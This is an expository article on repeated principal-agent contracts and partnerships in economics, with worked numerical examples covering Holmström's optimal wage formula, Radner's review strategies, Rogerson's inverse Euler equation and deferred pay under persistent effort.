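# Repeated principal-agent contracts and the partnership problem

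## The agency problem, the partnership problem and what repetition adds

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the agent, works on behalf of another, the principal, who cannot fully observe the work. The principal offers the contract and owns the output, and the agent chooses how much effort to put in. Examples include employers and workers, boards and chief executives, clients and lawyers, and insurers and policyholders. The principal sees only a result that depends partly on luck. Economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard. *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory* (Radner 1989) explains that the name comes from insurance, where a policyholder who finds precautions costly may take fewer of them once an insurer covers the loss.

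Many of these relationships last for years, so pay and future treatment can depend on a long record of results. The theory of repeated contracts studies how they should depend on that record. A related theory covers partnerships, in which several people share the output of their work and none can see another's effort. Both theories build on a single-period problem that took its present form in the 1970s. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces this problem from Spence and Zeckhauser's 1971 work on insurance, through papers by Ross and Mirrlees, to Holmström's 1979 article.

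### The problem in a single period

In the standard model, the principal is risk-neutral and cares only about average profit, while the agent is risk-averse and prefers a sure wage to a gamble with the same average. The usual justification is that the principal is richer or holds more diversified assets. Both parties know each other's preferences and the odds when they sign, so the principal can predict exactly how hard the agent will work under any contract, even without seeing the work.

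Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, writes the principal's problem as the choice of a pay schedule $s(x)$, which sets a wage for every result $x$, and an effort level $e$ that the schedule is meant to induce. The principal maximises the expected value of $x - s(x)$ under two conditions. The incentive constraint requires that the agent, facing this schedule, prefers $e$ to any other effort. The participation constraint requires that the agent expects at least the utility available elsewhere. The first best is the best outcome attainable if the principal could observe effort and write it into the contract. The second best is the best outcome attainable when effort is hidden, and the difference between the two is the loss from hidden effort.

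There is reasonable evidence that pay affects how hard people work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) cites Lazear's study of an auto glass company that switched from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the increase came from the average worker producing more, and the rest came from more productive people choosing to work there. The predicted trade-off between incentives and risk is harder to test because people who mind risk less tend to pick riskier jobs.

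### A worked example

Suppose work ends in either success or failure. Success has probability 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 otherwise. Effort lowers the agent's utility by 1. A wage of $w$ gives utility $\sqrt{w}$, so each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, which makes the agent risk-averse. The agent's outside utility is 4.

If the principal could observe effort, it would require effort and pay a flat wage. A risk-averse agent must be paid more on average to accept a risky wage, and a risk-neutral principal gains nothing by imposing one. The flat wage must provide utility of 5, with 4 to match the outside option and 1 to compensate for effort, so the wage is 25.

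With effort hidden, a flat wage of 25 fails at once. An agent who does nothing keeps the full 5, while one who works ends up with 4. Pay has to differ between success and failure. Write $u_S$ and $u_F$ for the utility of the wage in each case. The participation constraint is

$$0.8\,u_S + 0.2\,u_F - 1 \ge 4,$$

and the incentive constraint is

$$0.8\,u_S + 0.2\,u_F - 1 \ge 0.4\,u_S + 0.6\,u_F, \quad\text{that is,}\quad u_S - u_F \ge 2.5.$$

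Both constraints hold with equality in the cheapest contract. If the agent's expected utility exceeded 4, the principal could pay less by lowering $u_S$ and $u_F$ by the same small amount, without changing the gap between them. If the gap exceeded 2.5, the principal could narrow it while keeping expected utility the same, and so pay the agent less for bearing risk. Solving the two equations gives $u_S$ and $u_F$.

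| Result | Probability with effort | Probability without effort | Utility of the wage | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |

The expected wage is $0.8 \times 30.25 + 0.2 \times 9 = 26$, against 25 with visible effort, so hidden effort costs the principal 1. This extra 1 only compensates the agent for risk, and the agent's expected utility net of effort is 4 in both cases. With square-root utility, the wage is the square of the utility it provides, so the expected wage equals the square of average utility, 25, plus the variance of utility, which is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 2.5^2 = 1$.

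The principal could also give up on effort and pay a flat wage of 16, which gives the agent exactly the outside utility. Inducing effort costs 10 more in expected wages and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth at least 25 more than a failure. If the principal could observe effort, the threshold would be 22.5. So if the difference is 24, the principal forgoes effort that would be worthwhile if it were observable.

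Holmström's general solution explains why the wages sit where they do. For a principal who wants high effort ($H$) instead of low ($L$), the best schedule satisfies

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right].$$

Here $u'$ is the extra utility from a little more money, $f_H(x)$ and $f_L(x)$ are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive numbers that measure how much the participation and incentive constraints cost the principal. In the example $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 2$. Without the incentive term, the agent would get a utility of 5 whatever the result. With it, success adds 0.5 and failure subtracts 2. Failure has the larger effect because it is stronger evidence about effort. It is three times as likely under low effort as under high effort, while success is only twice as likely under high effort as under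 low effort.

So the principal sets pay like a statistician trying to infer whether the agent made an effort. This is odd because, as Holmström points out, the principal already knows, given the contract, that the agent worked. An agent who fails has been unlucky but still loses pay, because a principal who always forgave bad luck would get no effort.

The same logic determines which information belongs in a contract. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal is valuable exactly when it carries information about the agent's action that the result does not already carry. If output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, any output below the agreed effort proves slacking. A flat wage with a heavy penalty for output below that level then achieves the first best, since a diligent agent never incurs the penalty. Mirrlees found that the first best can also be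 approached with bell-shaped (normal) noise, where no result is ever conclusive. Very bad results are such strong evidence of low effort that a harsh enough penalty, imposed only for rare enough events, gets as close to the first best as one likes, provided nothing limits how badly the agent can suffer.

Real contracts have such limits because people have limited wealth and many labour contracts set a wage floor. These limits create a cost of hidden effort even when no one is risk-averse.

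### The same example with a wage floor

Now suppose the agent is risk-neutral, so that utility equals the wage, and outside utility is zero. The odds and the cost of effort stay the same. If there is no floor on the wage, the principal loses nothing from being unable to observe effort. The principal can sell the agent a franchise, taking a fixed fee and letting the agent keep the whole output. The agent then weighs the full gain from effort against its cost. In the success-or-failure setting, the principal could equally pay 1.5 after success and charge 1 after failure. The difference between the two outcomes is the required 2.5, and expected pay is 1, which equals the cost of effort.

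Limited liability means the agent cannot be made to pay, which rules out the charge. The cheapest remaining contract pays nothing after failure and a bonus of 2.5 after success. Expected pay is 2 and effort costs 1, so the agent earns a rent of 1, a surplus over the pay needed to attract someone to the work and compensate them for it.

In the risk-averse version, the extra unit compensates the agent for bearing risk; here the agent keeps it as rent. The extra unit still distorts the principal's choice. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 and costs 1, so it is worth having whenever success is worth at least 2.5 more than failure. But the principal has to pay 2 for it, and so wants it only when the difference is at least 5. The floor on pay matters because the agent's alternatives are poor. With the earlier outside utility of 4, the principal could pay 5.5 after success and 3 after failure,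 and the agent would earn no rent.

### What repetition adds

Let the same two parties meet period after period, with fresh and independent luck each time. Comparing payoffs at different dates requires a discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A party who receives $u_t$ in period $t$ values the whole stream at

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\,t-1}u_t.$$

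The factor $1-\delta$ puts long-run payoffs on the same scale as one-period payoffs, so a constant stream of 5 is worth 5. A patient party has a $\delta$ close to 1.

The history at a given date is the record of publicly observed results and payments so far. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, lets each party act on everything it has observed. The principal knows the history, and the agent also knows the effort behind it. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every record a party might face. Such rules get large quickly because ten periods of success or failure allow 1,024 sequences of results, and a contract could in principle set a different wage after each.

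Repetition helps the principal partly by providing better evidence of whether the agent worked. In a single period, a working agent fails one time in five, so one failure is weak evidence of slacking. Over 100 periods, an agent who always works averages 80 successes and one who never works averages 40. A pass mark of 60 would misclassify fewer than one in ten thousand agents of either kind. A long record therefore comes close to the conclusive evidence that makes the first best attainable in one period, although an agent who slacks only occasionally is much harder to detect.

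Repetition also lets the principal spread rewards over more dates. In the example, the price of risk grows with the square of the gap between the rewards for success and failure, so splitting a gap of 2.5 into gaps of 1.25 on two dates halves the total price, ignoring discounting. Radner calls this a form of insurance, because pay that depends on results over several periods exposes the agent less to luck in any one period. An agent with ample savings or easy credit could smooth out the luck privately. Radner leaves this out on the grounds that the swings in a firm's profits are often too large for a manager's own wealth to absorb.

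Repetition also lets the principal threaten to end the relationship. Suppose an agent expects 1 unit of utility above the outside option in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that prospect is worth 9 units today. If a failure this period would end the relationship and idleness raises the chance of failure by 0.4, idling saves the agent 1 unit but causes an expected loss of 3.6. The threat alone is enough to induce effort, with no bonus. At a discount factor of 0.5, the prospect is worth only 1 unit, so the expected loss is 0.4 and the threat fails. The break-even discount factor is about 0.71.

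These gains partly conflict, because reliable evidence takes time to build up and a distant punishment deters an impatient agent less. Repetition also benefits the agent, who can adjust effort to the record so far. In Holmström's example, a salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, pushes sales into the next month.

### Agency and partnership

In the agency problems covered so far, one party's effort is hidden and the other party takes the residual, the output left after wages. In a partnership, as Radner defines it, the partners all observe their joint output but not each other's actions, and a sharing rule divides the output among them. A bad result may come from bad luck or from any one of the partners, and they cannot tell which from the output alone.

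In an agency relationship, the principal keeps the wage that the agent loses after a failure. The principal has no hidden effort to supply, so this gain does not weaken the principal's incentives. Partners, by contrast, face budget balance, the requirement that their shares add up to exactly what they produced, so whatever one partner loses, another must receive. Holmstrom (1982) argues in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that this gives a principal a new role, running incentive schemes that do not balance the budget among those who do the work. Without a principal, each partner bears the full cost of extra effort but collects only a share of the return, so partners put in too little effort, as a later section proves.

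In this literature, the "partnership approach" means analysing long-run incentives as a repeated game of this second kind, in which everyone's effort is hidden, everyone sees the same noisy result, and each party chooses its current effort based on the history. The term does not refer to a cooperative style of management. The analyst looks for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, and asks how much of the first best they can achieve.

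Agency and partnership problems differ in whose effort is hidden. This is easy to confuse with the difference between binding and self-enforcing contracts, but agency contracts can be self-enforcing too. In Radner's 1985 article on agency, neither side can commit itself beyond the current period, and the arrangement survives only because both prefer to continue it. The difference between the two problems looks minor formally, and Radner treats the principal-agent model as a special case of the partnership model in which one partner's action has no effect on the output.

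Radner shows that equilibria in the repeated agency problem come as close to efficiency as one likes when both parties are patient enough. But in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) construct a partnership of two people who split the proceeds of success equally. They prove that every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the partners are, as long as they discount the future at all.

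## Reviewing performance over many periods

In Radner's 1985 proof that patient parties come close to efficiency, the principal pays a steady wage and checks the accumulated results at fixed intervals. Radner calls such rules "review strategies" and likens them to the control charts that factories use to monitor quality.

### How a review works

In each period the work succeeds or fails, and the agent's effort sets the probability of success. If the parties met only once, the principal would tie pay to the result, and the equilibrium would be inefficient. Over many periods, they aim instead for an efficient arrangement that both strictly prefer, in which the agent receives a flat wage and works hard enough to succeed with probability $\hat a$.

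1. For $R$ periods the principal pays the flat wage, whatever the results.
2. After period $R$ the principal compares the number of successes with a quota, $q = R\hat a - B$. An agent who works as agreed expects $R\hat a$ successes, and $B$ is a margin for bad luck.
3. If the count reaches the quota, a new review starts from zero.
4. If the count falls short, the parties play the one-period equilibrium for $M$ periods, with its risky pay and lower payoffs for both. Then a new review starts from zero.

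The agent is not directly penalized for a single failure, so the agent bears little risk. The agent works to avoid the penalty phase, which is mild because it only returns the agent to the terms of a one-off contract. The scheme therefore does not need the extreme punishments in Mirrlees's single-period result.

### The margin and the penalty

Suppose the target success rate is 0.8 and a review lasts 400 periods. An agent who works throughout expects 320 successes, with a standard deviation of 8. A quota of 296 is 24 successes, or three standard deviations, below that mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity lies at least $k$ standard deviations from its mean is at most $1/k^2$, so a diligent agent fails the review with probability at most 1/9. The true probability is below two in a thousand, but Radner's proof needs only the looser Chebyshev bound, which holds for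 any distribution.

The margin also lets the agent fall short by 24 successes in 400 periods, or 6 percentage points per period. To approach efficiency, the principal has to shrink both the risk of failing a diligent agent and the shortfall that goes unpunished. Longer reviews can do both if the margin grows at the right speed. Radner sets

$$B = \beta R^{\rho}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \rho < 1,$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Luck typically moves the total by an amount proportional to $\sqrt R$, so a margin that grows faster than $\sqrt R$ eventually covers almost all bad luck. A margin that grows more slowly than $R$ becomes negligible per period. The table starts from the margin of 24 at 400 periods and lengthens the review to 10,000, where the standard deviation is 40.

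| Power $\rho$ | Margin at $R = 10{,}000$ | Bound on failing a diligent agent | Tolerated shortfall per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 268 | 0.02 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 600 | 0.004 | 6% |

A longer review reduces both the bound and the tolerated shortfall only if the power is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the bound stays at 1/9, and at 1 the tolerated shortfall stays at 6 percent.

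The penalty has to lengthen in proportion to the review, so Radner sets $M = \mu R$ for some constant $\mu$. An agent who idles through a whole review saves effort in all $R$ periods, so a penalty of fixed length would stop deterring idling as reviews got longer. A diligent agent loses little from a long penalty because it rarely happens.

The earlier worked example with a risk-averse agent shows how long the penalty may have to be. The one-period contract cost the principal an expected wage of 26 and gave the agent a utility of 4 after effort. With a flat wage of 25.5 and full effort, the principal saves 0.5 and the agent's utility rises by about 0.05. Idling raises the agent's utility by 1 in each period of the review, while each penalty period lowers it by only 0.05. Even without discounting, the agent does better by idling through every review than by working through it unless the penalty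 lasts about 20 times as long as the review, or about 8,000 periods for a review of 400.

### Why the agent works

The agent's best response to such a scheme is complicated, since the right effort in each period depends on the count so far and the time left. Radner avoids computing it and works with bounds. Let $\hat v$ be the agent's payoff per period under the target arrangement, $v^*$ the payoff in the one-period equilibrium, and $\phi$ the chance that a diligent agent fails a review. An agent who always works as agreed gets, in the limit of no discounting,

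$$\frac{R\,\hat v + \phi M\, v^*}{R + \phi M}.$$

This is an average of the two payoffs, weighted by the expected lengths of the review and penalty phases. When $\phi$ is small, it is close to $\hat v$. The agent's best response must give the agent at least this payoff. But an agent who often failed reviews would spend so long in penalty phases that their payoff would drop below this level, so the best response passes nearly every review. An agent who passes has produced at least the quota, so the principal also gets nearly the target payoff.

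The resulting theorem covers any target that both parties strictly prefer to the one-period equilibrium. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a review length and a threshold below 1 for each party's discount factor such that suitable review strategies form an equilibrium when both discount factors exceed their thresholds. Each party then gets at least its target payoff minus $\varepsilon$, and the agent fails a review with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The two discount factors may differ. Neither party can gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that doesn't use reviews.

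The proof fixes the length of the review first and then requires enough patience that discounting within one review hardly matters. The patience required can be great. In the example with a flat wage of 25.5 and 400 periods, even if failing a review brought a permanent penalty, idling through the first review would give the agent a higher payoff than working unless the agent's discount factor exceeded about 0.9999. If a period is a day, an agent at this threshold discounts payoffs a year away by about 4 percent, which is ordinary. If a period is a month, the agent discounts them by only about 0.15 percent, and few people are that patient.

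Radner extends the theorem to outputs with many possible levels, to risk-averse principals, and to agents who privately learn something about current conditions before choosing their effort. But the proof relies on conditions being independent across periods, so it would not generally hold if the agent observed an event at the start that affected payoffs throughout the relationship.

### Why the principal keeps paying

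The principal also has a reason to deviate. An agent who is well ahead of the quota can take it easy for the rest of the review, and the principal would then like to replace the flat wage with pay tied to results. No contract prevents this, because the principal's promises bind for only one period at a time.

The agent's counter-threat prevents the principal from cutting a review short. If the principal departs from the flat wage during a review, then for the rest of that review and the next $M'$ periods, the agent chooses whatever effort is best for the current period alone. The principal can then do no better than offer the one-period equilibrium contract. The principal therefore gains for at most $R$ periods by cutting a review short, then earns lower profits for a long time.

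The threat length $M'$ must exceed $M$ because the agent might already be failing the current review, in which case the principal faces $M$ poor periods anyway and a shorter threat would add nothing. If the parties are patient, an $M'$ proportional to the review length is enough. Since the principal never departs from the flat wage in equilibrium, the agent never carries out the threat, and its length does not affect anyone's payoff. The threats on both sides are credible because each party is playing a best reply to the other during a penalty phase.

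A principal who could permanently commit to a plan would do at least as well as under a review strategy, so the outcome would also be nearly efficient. The ability to commit therefore adds little in this model when both parties are patient.

### Coasting and giving up

Radner points out that review strategies are probably not second best for a given discount factor, meaning that some other equilibrium could make one party better off without hurting the other. Incentives disappear near the end of many reviews. With a quota of 296, an agent who works steadily reaches it around period 370 and has no reason to work in the last 30 periods. An agent who has had bad luck and has only 240 successes after 350 periods may give up, since even 50 successes in a row would leave the total at 290.

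Coasting takes up a smaller share of a longer review. With 10,000 periods and a quota of 7,732, a steady worker finishes around period 9,665 and can coast for about 3 percent of the review, instead of 7.5 percent. The scheme can therefore waste effort in every review and still approach the first best.

Radner suggested two repairs. The principal could give the agent a share of each success beyond the quota, so that an agent who is ahead has a reason to continue. The principal could also lengthen the penalty as the shortfall grows, so that an agent who is certain to fail still gains from each extra success. Radner expected both changes to increase efficiency but did not know whether they would achieve the second best.

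Another remedy is to hide the running count from the agent, who then cannot tell when to reduce effort. *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares relationships in which everyone sees the results with relationships in which only a principal who can commit to a plan sees them. Hiding results never reduces what the parties can achieve, because it leaves the agent with fewer ways to deviate, but the gain is small when the parties are patient.

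They measure how fast inefficiency vanishes as the discount factor $\delta$ approaches 1. When the frontier of feasible payoffs is smooth, as in standard agency models with a risk-averse agent, inefficiency is proportional to $1-\delta$ whether or not the agent sees the results. When the frontier has kinks, as it does with finitely many actions, inefficiency shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{1-\delta}$, and hiding results from the agent improves on this by at most a logarithmic factor. Pooling results over many periods gives more precise evidence but requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects nearly cancel. So patient parties lose little by using contracts that adjust the agent's prospects after every result. A later section derives these contracts exactly.

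### Earlier results without discounting

Before Radner's 1985 article, Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, applied the idea of judging people by their long-run record to offences that they can commit by accident, such as leaving an item off a tax return. Even a careful person commits the offence with some probability $\alpha$ in each period, and the authorities cannot tell accident from intent. In a single encounter they must either punish the innocent or encourage deliberate offences.

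With repetition, the authorities can punish an offence only when the person's past frequency of offences exceeds $\alpha$ plus a margin that shrinks over time. After $t$ periods, Rubinstein's margin is

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{2k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln\ln t}{t}}, \qquad k > 1.$$

With an accident rate of 10 percent and $k$ just above 1, the margin is about 5 percentage points after 100 periods and 0.6 points after 10,000. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far averages stray from their expected value and implies that a careful person exceeds the margin only finitely many times. With no margin, the authorities would punish even a careful person infinitely often. With a fixed margin, people could deliberately offend often enough to raise their rate by half the margin forever and almost never face punishment.

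Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, use the same device to explain no-claims discounts. An insurer offers full cover, so in a single contract the owner of the asset takes no care. In the repeated relationship, the insurer charges a low premium as long as the owner's average claim stays within a shrinking margin of what proper care would produce. Otherwise it charges a premium so high that the owner would be better off without insurance. The owner's best response is to take proper care in every period. The high premium ends as soon as the average claim falls back within the margin, so the owner can always repair a bad record. Unlike Radner's principal, this insurer cannot depart from its announced plan.

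Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, studied relationships that end after a known number of periods. If the relationship is long enough, the parties can get within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of an efficient agreement, but only in an approximate equilibrium, where a party may still gain up to $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Rubinstein and Yaari note that once punishment starts in this scheme, it continues until the end of the game.

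In Rubinstein's model and in the insurance model, the parties care only about their average payoff over an infinite future. No finite run of mistaken punishments or spell of idleness affects that average, however long it is. Both matter if the parties discount the future. An agent with 10,000 periods of good results could idle for a couple of hundred periods before failing a test based on the whole record, and an agent who discounts the future would benefit from doing so. Radner's 1985 reviews limit this problem because each review starts a new record.

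### Formal hypothesis tests in repeated games

Modern statistics offers better tests than a quota with a Chebyshev bound. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, build such tests into the strategies of a repeated game. The players agree to randomise over actions with certain probabilities, but each sees only the actions the others take, so the hidden choice is a set of probabilities instead of a level of effort. Players cooperate until a test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is following the agreement, and then switch permanently to a one-period equilibrium. One of the paper's parallels is anti-doping enforcement, where officials track an athlete's blood values over the years and impose sanctions when natural variation becomes an unlikely explanation.

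One version of the strategy tests the whole record continuously. After each action, the players multiply the acting player's running score by the ratio of the action's estimated frequency to its agreed probability. If a player keeps to the agreement, the expected score never rises, so large scores are rare. With two players and a 5 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm over the entire infinite game, punishment starts when either player's score reaches 40. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) uses similar scores, called e-processes, in a hidden-type problem to design contracts that deter agents who have no real effect to show.

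Detection is guaranteed only against players who switch to another fixed set of probabilities. A player with a long clean record could also deviate for some time before it showed in the score, so the strategies may not be an equilibrium after some histories.

The other version divides the game into blocks, as Radner's reviews do, and checks at the end of each block whether the frequencies of actions are close enough to the agreed ones. No deviation of any kind can then gain a player more than a small amount. Players can still take their most profitable actions early in a block and bring the frequencies back into line later, much as Radner's agent can coast. Because each block starts fresh, the strategies remain an approximate equilibrium after all but a few unlikely histories.

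In exchange, Capitaine and colleagues give up the overall limit on false alarms. Each block has a small chance of a false alarm, so over an infinite horizon one eventually ends cooperation permanently. In Radner's scheme, by contrast, a diligent agent who fails a review returns to the flat wage after $M$ periods.

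## Why pay should depend on past results

Review strategies come close to the first best when the parties are patient enough, but they are not the cheapest contract for a relationship of a given length. *Repeated Moral Hazard* (Rogerson, 1985) studies the cheapest contract for a two-period relationship, the shortest in which pay can depend on a past result. The agent chooses an effort in each period, and luck is independent across the two, so the first result has no bearing on the second period's work. The cheapest contract still makes second-period pay depend on the first result.

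Rogerson assumes full commitment, so the contract binds both sides permanently once they sign it. The contract sets a wage $w_i$ for each first-period result $i$, and a second-period wage $w_{ij}$ for result $i$ followed by result $j$. The principal is risk-neutral, and both parties have the same discount factor $\delta$. The agent can neither save nor borrow, so he spends each wage in the period it is paid.

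### Shifting utility between periods

We can find a condition that the cheapest contract must meet by making a small change to it. After one first-period result, say success, the principal can lower the agent's utility by a small amount $\varepsilon$ today and raise it by $\varepsilon/\delta$ tomorrow, whatever the second result is. The agent loses $\varepsilon$ today and gains the same amount in present value, so every plan of effort is worth the same to the agent as before. The participation constraint and all the incentive constraints therefore still hold.

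Only the principal's wage bill changes. An extra unit of money gives the agent $u'(w)$ of extra utility, so an extra unit of utility costs the principal $1/u'(w)$. If this cost were higher today than it is expected to be tomorrow, the principal could save money by postponing some utility. If it were lower, the principal could save by bringing some forward. So in the cheapest contract the two costs are equal:

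$$\frac{1}{u'(w_i)}=\sum_j p_j\,\frac{1}{u'(w_{ij})},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of the second result $j$ when the agent works as agreed. This is the inverse Euler equation. The ordinary Euler equation describes a person who saves freely, and it equates marginal utility today with expected marginal utility tomorrow. Rogerson's condition equates their reciprocals.

The same argument works if the principal can earn a gross return $R$ on money between the periods, but the right-hand side is then divided by $\delta R$, as *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions* shows. It also works if the principal is risk-averse, with each reciprocal multiplied by the principal's marginal utility of profit.

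Suppose the contract has no memory, so that second-period wages don't depend on the first result. The right-hand side is then the same after every first result, so the left-hand side must be too, which makes the first-period wage flat. Georgiadis concludes in *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems* that neither wage would depend on the first result, so the agent would have no reason to work in the first period.

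### The example over two periods

If the earlier worked example with the risk-averse agent runs for two periods without discounting, the principal could repeat the single-period contract, paying 30.25 for a success and 9 for a failure each time, at a total expected wage of 52. With square-root utility, $1/u'(w)=2\sqrt{w}$, so at the margin an extra unit of utility costs the principal twice the utility the agent already gets from the wage.

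After an early success, an extra unit of utility costs the principal 11 today and 10 on average tomorrow. The principal saves by postponing part of the reward, and moving 0.25 units to tomorrow brings both costs to 10.5. After an early failure, an extra unit costs 6 today and 10 on average tomorrow, so the principal saves by postponing part of the penalty. Giving the agent 1 more unit today and 1 less tomorrow brings both costs to 8.

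| Results so far | Wage without memory | Wage with memory | Utility of the wage with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.25 | 27.56 | 5.25 |
| Failure | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Success, then success | 30.25 | 33.06 | 5.75 |
| Success, then failure | 9 | 10.56 | 3.25 |
| Failure, then success | 30.25 | 20.25 | 4.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The total expected wage falls from 52 to 51.5, still above the first-best level of 50. Splitting the first period's gap of 2.5 equally between the two periods' wages halves the risk premium for that period's effort, from 1 to 0.5. The second period's effort still requires a premium of 1, because there is no later period over which to spread its reward.

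The contract relies heavily on commitment. After an early failure, the agent expects a second-period utility of 3 net of effort, less than the 4 available elsewhere, and would quit if free to do so. After an early success, the principal expects to pay 28.56 in the second period, although a newcomer would do the same work for 26.

Some experimental evidence suggests that principals see the advantage. In *Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory*, Nieken and Schmitz tested the two-period problem in the laboratory and concluded that principals may prefer contracts with memory for incentive reasons, even when nothing in the technology links the two periods.

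### Why the agent would like to save

Under the cheapest contract, the agent would like to save a little of today's pay for tomorrow. After an early success, an extra unit of money is worth about 0.095 units of utility today and is expected to be worth about 0.100 tomorrow. After an early failure, the figures are 0.125 and 0.139.

The same holds for any risk-averse agent whose second-period pay is uncertain. By Jensen's inequality, the average of several different positive numbers exceeds the reciprocal of their average reciprocal, so the inverse Euler equation implies

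$$u'(w_i)<\sum_j p_j\,u'(w_{ij}).$$

Georgiadis calls such a contract front-loaded. The term can mislead because it refers to marginal utility, and wages may still rise. In the example, the expected wage rises by 1 after either first result. The agent wants to save anyway, in case of failure in the second period.

The principal wants to prevent that cushion because it weakens the incentive of further pay. A person with money in the bank suffers less from a low wage, so savings shrink the gap in utility between success and failure. In the second period, that gap is exactly the 2.5 needed to make the agent work, so any saving makes it too small. After an early success, an agent who could save in secret would do best to put aside about 5.6 of the 27.56 and then stop working. A later section covers contracts for agents whose savings the principal cannot see.

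The same problem arises in taxation, where a government wants to insure people against low earning ability that it cannot observe. Koeppl (2014), in *New Dynamic Public Finance*, explains that a uniform tax on savings would not be enough, because people could save more and then pass themselves off as less able. The tax has to depend on earnings, with a high rate on the wealth of people who turn out to consume little and a low or negative rate on the wealth of those who consume a lot. This tax makes saving riskier and raises no revenue overall.

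### What the condition leaves open

The inverse Euler equation governs how the principal spreads a reward over time, but the incentive constraints determine how large the reward must be. For example, a flat wage of 25 in both periods satisfies the equation, but the agent would never work under it.

The equation also doesn't determine whether pay rises or falls on average. Koeppl's account of Rogerson's results shows that this depends on the shape of $1/u'$. The expected wage rises if $1/u'$ is concave, as with square-root utility, and falls if it is convex. With logarithmic utility, $1/u'(w)=w$, so the expected wage next period equals the wage today. Logarithmic utility has a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1. For other utility functions with a constant coefficient, the expected wage rises if the coefficient is below 1 and falls if the agent is more risk-averse than that.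 A rising wage profile by itself is therefore not evidence that an employer is deferring pay to motivate people.

Very different contracts can satisfy the equation even when they start with the same wages. An example comes from changing how long effort matters.

### When effort has lasting effects

In Rogerson's model, the agent affects only the current period's output, but a chief executive's strategy or a loan officer's choice of borrowers affects results for years. *Unobservable Persistent Productivity and Long Term Contracts* (Hopenhayn and Jarque, 2009) studies the extreme case, in which the agent makes one hidden effort at the start that determines the odds of every later result. All the results are then evidence about that one decision, so the problem reduces to the single-period one, and Holmström's formula for the best wages applies with the whole history in place of the single result.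 In every period, the more strongly the history suggests idleness, the lower the wage.

Suppose that in the running example a single effort at the start lowers the agent's utility by 2 and raises the chance of success in both periods from 0.4 to 0.8. The total disutility of effort is the same as before, and so are the first-period wages of 27.56 and 16, but the second-period wages differ.

| Results | Second-period wage, separate effort each period | Second-period wage, one lasting effort |
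|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 33.06 | 28.89 |
| Success, then failure | 10.56 | 22.56 |
| Failure, then success | 20.25 | 22.56 |
| Failure, then failure | 4 | 1 |

Both sets of wages satisfy the inverse Euler equation. With one lasting effort, the order of the results doesn't matter, because a success and a failure are equally good evidence in either order. Failing rather than succeeding the second time lowers the agent's utility by only 0.625 after an early success, but by 3.75 after an early failure. Two failures are nine times as likely for an idle agent as for a diligent one, so they carry the harshest penalty. With separate efforts, the difference is 2.5 in both cases, because the agent needs fresh motivation whatever the first result was.

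Hopenhayn and Jarque find the same pattern in a four-period example. The variance of the agent's last-period utility is 0.26 after three failures and 0.02 after three successes. With a separate effort in each period, the variance is 0.44 regardless of past results.

Lasting effects lower the total expected wage here from 51.5 to 51, because the principal has one decision to motivate and two results to judge it by. The longer the effect lasts, the more evidence the principal has and the lower the expected wage. If the effect never fades and the agent's utility has no lower bound, an endless contract can come arbitrarily close to the first best, for the same reason as in Mirrlees's single-period result.

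### Whether lasting effects justify deferred pay

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the United States and Europe pressed banks to defer bonuses, reasoning that bad loans take time to show. Jarque and Prescott (2015), in *Deferred pay for bank employees*, find this reasoning incomplete. When early effort affects later output more strongly, later results are more informative about that effort, which favours basing pay on them. But better information also lets the principal vary pay less, which lowers expected pay, especially in the second period, when pay varies most. In one of their examples, as effort becomes more persistent, the ratio of second-period to first-period pay rises slightly and then falls slightly, staying below 1.02 throughout.

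They also find many cases in which the principal defers more pay when effort has no lasting effect. In the running example, for instance, expected pay rises from 25.25 to 26.25 with separate efforts, but only to 25.75 with one lasting effort.

Jarque and Prescott give the principal and the agent the same discount factor. If the agent is instead more impatient than the principal, delaying pay has a direct cost. In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find the best payment date by weighing the value of the evidence that arrives during the delay against this cost and the agent's need for steady consumption.

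### Repeated efforts that last

Most jobs require continuing effort, and that effort has lasting effects. In *Repeated Moral Hazard with Persistence*, Mukoyama and Şahin (2004) let the agent choose effort in each of two periods, with the first effort also affecting the second result. They find that the principal may do best to ignore the first result.

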